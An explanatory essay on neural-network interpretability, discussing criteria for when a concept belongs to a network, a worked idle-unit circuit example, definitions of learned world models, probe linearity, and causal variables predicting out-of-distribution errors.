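Even someone who only wants to control a model has reason to care why steering works, because an edit that works for the wrong reason can fail in a new context. Grant and colleagues extend their example with a third answer, "C", which the network normally gives only when a separate context signal exceeds 1. After the edit that activates u₃, the network answers "A" as intended while the signal is below 0.75, but it answers "C" when the signal is between 0.75 and 1. Tests with the signal below 0.75 would have missed this failure.

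## When can a concept be said to belong to the network itself?

Accurate probes and successful edits can both mislead, so neither is enough to show that a concept belongs to a network. Philosophers of cognitive science have faced the same problem with brains. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding took three conditions that many of these philosophers accept and turned each into an experiment on neural networks.

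### Three criteria

The conditions concern a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, and the activations at one layer:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the network uses this information to do its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations can get the property wrong.

An accurate probe is enough to establish the first. To test for use, the researcher removes some of that information, as in amnesic probing. Ideally, the edit would disturb exactly what the later layers read, but nobody knows how they read it. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins. If h is the activations and a(h) the edited version, then every accurate probe g that could plausibly resemble the later layers' way of reading should become less certain:

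H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

where H is the entropy of the probe's prediction. Probes for all other properties should predict nearly the same as before.

The output also has to get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the model uses the subject's grammatical number to choose the verb, removing this information should bring both figures closer to 50%. If the model switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, the edit has damaged something other than grammatical number.

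Misrepresentation is different from having no information. A network whose activations never track parts of speech can't be wrong about them. To test for it, Harding proposes pushing the probes' predictions towards a chosen set of probabilities q:

D(q, g(a(h))) < D(q, g(h))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Harding calls this a "modify" intervention, or a "correct" intervention if q is the true label. If correcting the activations improves a wrong output in the expected way, they had misrepresented the property.

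For example, suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher edits the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, and leaves everything else alone. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the suspicion was probably right. Most of the replacement edits described so far deliberately caused errors, whereas this one is meant to explain an error the network already makes.

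No experiment can fully meet these conditions, because nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property. Harding accepts this and treats the strength of the evidence as a matter of degree.

The third criterion also needs a standard of correctness. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss the idea that training supplies one by selecting internal states for their effects. On this view, a state that training has kept because it tracks a property has the function of tracking it, so its activation for anything else is an error. Their main example is a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge. The feature can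 therefore drive the output, but activations so far outside the normal range are weak evidence about how the model normally uses it.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to tying representation to success. Someone who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map. Yetman therefore requires only that the information enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that small changes in the surroundings don't disrupt. A language model told to answer falsely might use information about the truth to get every answer wrong. Harding's tests can handle this case, because the researcher can define the task as answering falsely.

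### A circuit with an idle unit

The circuit by Geiger, Harding and Icard that never compares the second pair is a hard case for the three criteria. It takes four bits, A₁ to A₄, and has two units between input and output:

D₁ = "A₁ equals A₂"

D₂ = the final answer, computed from all four bits in one step

output = D₂

Nothing reads D₁, so we could delete it without changing any answer. But we can re-describe the two units as B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = "D₁ equals D₂":

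| First pair | Second pair | D₁ | D₂ | B₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Different | Same | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Same | Different | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Different | Different | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |

B₂ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches, and the answer is always whether B₁ equals B₂. So the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results fits perfectly.

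It also fits after interventions. If we set B₁ to 1 in the table's second row and leave B₂ at 1, converting back gives D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 1, so the answer changes to "yes", as the algorithm predicts. If we match B₁ to D₁ alone and swap only that unit, the answer never changes and the interchange intervention accuracy is 50%, which is chance.

D₁ meets the information criterion for the first pair. Whether the circuit uses that information depends on what we hold fixed. Any two of the first comparison, the second comparison and the answer determine the third, so changing the first comparison means changing at least one of the others. The output stays the same if we keep the answer in D₂ fixed, but if we keep the second comparison fixed, D₂ has to change, and the output changes with it.

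Harding's restriction on probes suggests that we should choose to hold the answer fixed. The probes should resemble what the rest of the circuit can do. It only copies D₂, and copying is a linear operation, so the probes should be linear. A linear probe can read the answer from D₂, but it can't read the second comparison from D₁ and D₂, for the same reason that it couldn't read "a equals b" in the toy network. With the answer held fixed, D₁ fails the test of use. It also fails the third test, because correcting a wrong value in D₁ would never improve an answer. Training on the task wouldn't give D₁ a function either, because a unit with no outgoing connections has no effect on the error that training reduces.

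Geiger, Harding and Icard are more permissive. They argue that the first comparison can be represented by an operation on the circuit, in this case fixing D₁ and rewriting the rule for D₂, rather than by a unit or a set of activations. On this view, the circuit meets all three criteria and implements the two-step algorithm. They think people who feel it doesn't "really" run the algorithm are instead reacting to how poorly the algorithm explains what the circuit does.

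This reading makes the criteria too easy to meet. The operation supplies a comparison that the circuit lacks, and Sutter and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, suitable re-descriptions exist for every algorithm that gives the right answers. If all those algorithms meet the criteria, we can't use them to identify which algorithm the network runs.

The answer can also depend on what is inside D₂. If D₂ is a lookup table with 16 entries, nothing in the circuit compares the second pair. But if D₂ consists of smaller gates, two of which compare the pairs, the circuit does run the two-step algorithm, and D₁ is a redundant copy of one step. Sun and Toneva point out more generally that interpretations depend on the level of abstraction, so a circuit can have many interpretations, and an interpretation can be implemented in many ways.

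### A definition of a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose a definition for larger sets of concepts, such as the state of a game board. Let w be a state of the world, α(w) the input that the network receives from it, f₁ the part of the network up to some layer, and f₂ the rest. The layer contains a world model if some function g recovers a simplified description φ(w) of the world from the activations:

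g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

For Othello-GPT, w is a game, α(w) is the list of moves, φ(w) is the board, and g is a probe. Both g and φ have to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher chooses beforehand, usually linear functions for g. In practice, the two sides only have to be approximately equal.

So far, this is only decodability. Further conditions exclude trivial cases:

- A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input.
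- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function can read it from the output. A network trained to report the sentiment of a text, for instance, will unsurprisingly contain information about sentiment.
- It is *causal* if its value determines some aspect of the output that varies between inputs.

A causal world model is *complete* if it determines the whole output. It is *local* if it works only for some states of the world. According to the paper, local models are probably the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

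The first condition rules out more than one might expect. Counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography, so according to the paper, it is unproven that language models *learned* the place coordinates that Gurnee and Tegmark found. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that, for a system with n variables, 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct a smoothly distorted copy of the system's full state. A network given such measurements may also seem to have discovered hidden variables that were already present in its input.

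The causal condition requires the model's value to equal an aspect of the output. A copy of the board that no later layer uses would still satisfy this condition on ordinary inputs. The equality must therefore also hold for edited activations, and the paper recommends testing it on activations that no input produces.

If only linear functions count as simple, the definition says that the hand-built network that compares both pairs has a learned world model and the idle-unit circuit doesn't. In the hand-built network, a linear function can read both comparisons from the first hidden layer, but no linear function can read them from the four input bits or from the output, and the two comparisons together determine the answer. In the idle-unit circuit, no linear function can read the second comparison from D₁ and D₂. If functions with a hidden layer also count as simple, neither circuit has a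 learned world model, because such a function can compare the input bits directly.

### What counts as easy to read?

Probes are usually linear because a network's next layer begins by weighting and adding activations, so a single neuron there could respond to anything a linear probe can read. Neuroscientists often make the same assumption about brains.

Limiting probes to linear functions can still be too strict. An MLP with two hidden units can compare a and b, so the toy network's next layer could have used "a equals b" even though no linear probe could decode it. Attention also goes beyond linear functions, because it multiplies activations from different tokens together. The small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in the magnitude of their activations can evidently read it back.

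Linear probes can also be too lenient. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg warn that a layer with many activations gives a linear probe so much freedom that some linear function of them will probably match some simple aspect of the world. The weights in later layers might not read the direction that the probe finds.

Whether information counts as easy to read therefore depends on the layers after the one being probed. At the last layer of a language model, a linear probe is a good stand-in for the rest of the network, because little more than a weighted sum separates the activations from the output. At an early layer, the rest of the network could compute a great deal from the activations, and we would have to examine the later weights to find out what it does compute. Harding leaves open how to decide in general which probes are plausible stand-ins.

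### Does the concept work on new inputs?

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest judging an explanation by what it predicts beyond the cases used to find it. Suppose a child can do the pair task when one pair is shapes and the other is faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should still succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the internal state we took for "sameness" represents at most a limited kind of sameness. A good explanation should also help predict what a system will do after further training.

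A variable that belongs to the network itself should take the right value on new inputs, and mistakes in the variable should cause the network's mistakes.

The idle-unit circuit shows why both parts matter. It gives the same answers as a two-step circuit on all 16 inputs, but faults can distinguish them. If the two-step circuit wrongly judges the two bits in the second pair to be different when both are 1, it will be wrong on all four inputs that end in (1, 1). If D₂ is a lookup table with one wrong entry, say for (1, 0, 1, 1), only that answer will be wrong.

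The re-described variable B₂ would predict this mistake perfectly, but only because we calculate it from the answer. B₂ would also depend on the first pair, which a real comparison of the second pair wouldn't do. When the second pair is (1, 1), B₂ would be 0 if the first pair is (1, 0) and 1 otherwise.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model's internal variables predict its mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. The five tasks ranged from manipulating symbols to recalling facts and following instructions. In one, the model had to say whether an item's price was between two other prices. The unfamiliar version replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. This doesn't affect the right answer, but such changes lowered the models' accuracy.

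Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Take an algorithm that earlier researchers had proposed and checked for the task, and use distributed alignment search on familiar inputs to find its key variable V in the activations.
2. Run the model on a new input and record its answer Y and the value of V.
3. Copy this value into runs on several familiar inputs, leaving the rest of their activations, B, unchanged.
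4. Average the probability that these runs give the answer Y.

The average estimates

P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)]

If it is high, the answer depends on the variable and very little on the background, and the method predicts that the answer is correct. The researcher can make this prediction without knowing the right answer to the new input. A second method, value probing, measures how close the activations are to the boundary between two values of the variable.

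Huang and colleagues measured each method by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. On familiar inputs, their methods did about as well as the model's own confidence, or slightly better. On unfamiliar inputs, counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, which included probes trained directly to recognise correct answers.

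This is good evidence that variables with a causal role are more dependable than features that are merely decodable. It is weaker evidence about which algorithm a model runs, because the study didn't compare rival algorithms for the same task. A wrongly matched algorithm might also have predicted the mistakes, especially if its variable was close to the output and already contained the answer. The And-Or and And-Or-And networks of Sutter and colleagues would be a good test, since we know which algorithm each one uses. If generalisation is the right criterion, each network's own algorithm should predict its errors on unfamiliar inputs better than the other algorithm does, even when nonlinear maps match both algorithms to the network.

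### Is there one right description?

All these criteria assume there is a correct answer to find. A realist holds that one algorithm is the network's own, regardless of who describes the network or why. The alternative view is that descriptions of the network are only better or worse for a given purpose.

In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke compares this question to a dispute about whether people really have beliefs. Jerry Fodor thought beliefs correspond directly to physical things in the brain. Daniel Dennett thought they are real because they are useful for predicting behaviour, even if no single part of the brain corresponds to each one. Richard Rorty thought talk of beliefs reveals more about how we choose to describe people than about their minds. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace beliefs with better concepts. Goedecke sees the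 same options for concepts in neural networks and recommends trusting a pattern only if changing it changes what the model does.

Neuroscientists and philosophers also disagree about whether the brain computes. *Computation and Representation in Cognitive Neuroscience* (2018) describes an antirealist view that computation and representation are "at best helpful glosses and at worst misleading metaphors". Richmond (2022), in *How Computation Explains*, takes the milder position that computational explanations help scientists build clear models of causal structure without needing a metaphysical theory of computation. Sprevak, in *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, agrees with the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta that a simple model, if good enough for its purpose, is often preferable to one that tries to include every detail.

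Whether anything in the network uses D₁ does not depend on our purposes, though they do affect how much detail we want. Deleting D₁ would not change the network's answers.

The realist position gains support when one description correctly predicts results that played no part in finding it, such as the effects of conflicting values in two parts of a layer, how errors cluster, performance on unfamiliar inputs, or what changes after further training. The purpose-relative position gains support if several descriptions each work over a limited range and none works across all the ranges.

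Othello-GPT is an intermediate case. Edits to its internal board change its moves as the rules require, but it probably also uses shortcuts late in the game. A realist can reply that the network's own algorithm is a mixture of using the board and using shortcuts. That reply is convincing only if the mixture is simple enough for us to predict new results from it, such as when the network will use a shortcut. If we had to add a new rule for every kind of position, we would be recording what the network does rather than finding its algorithm.
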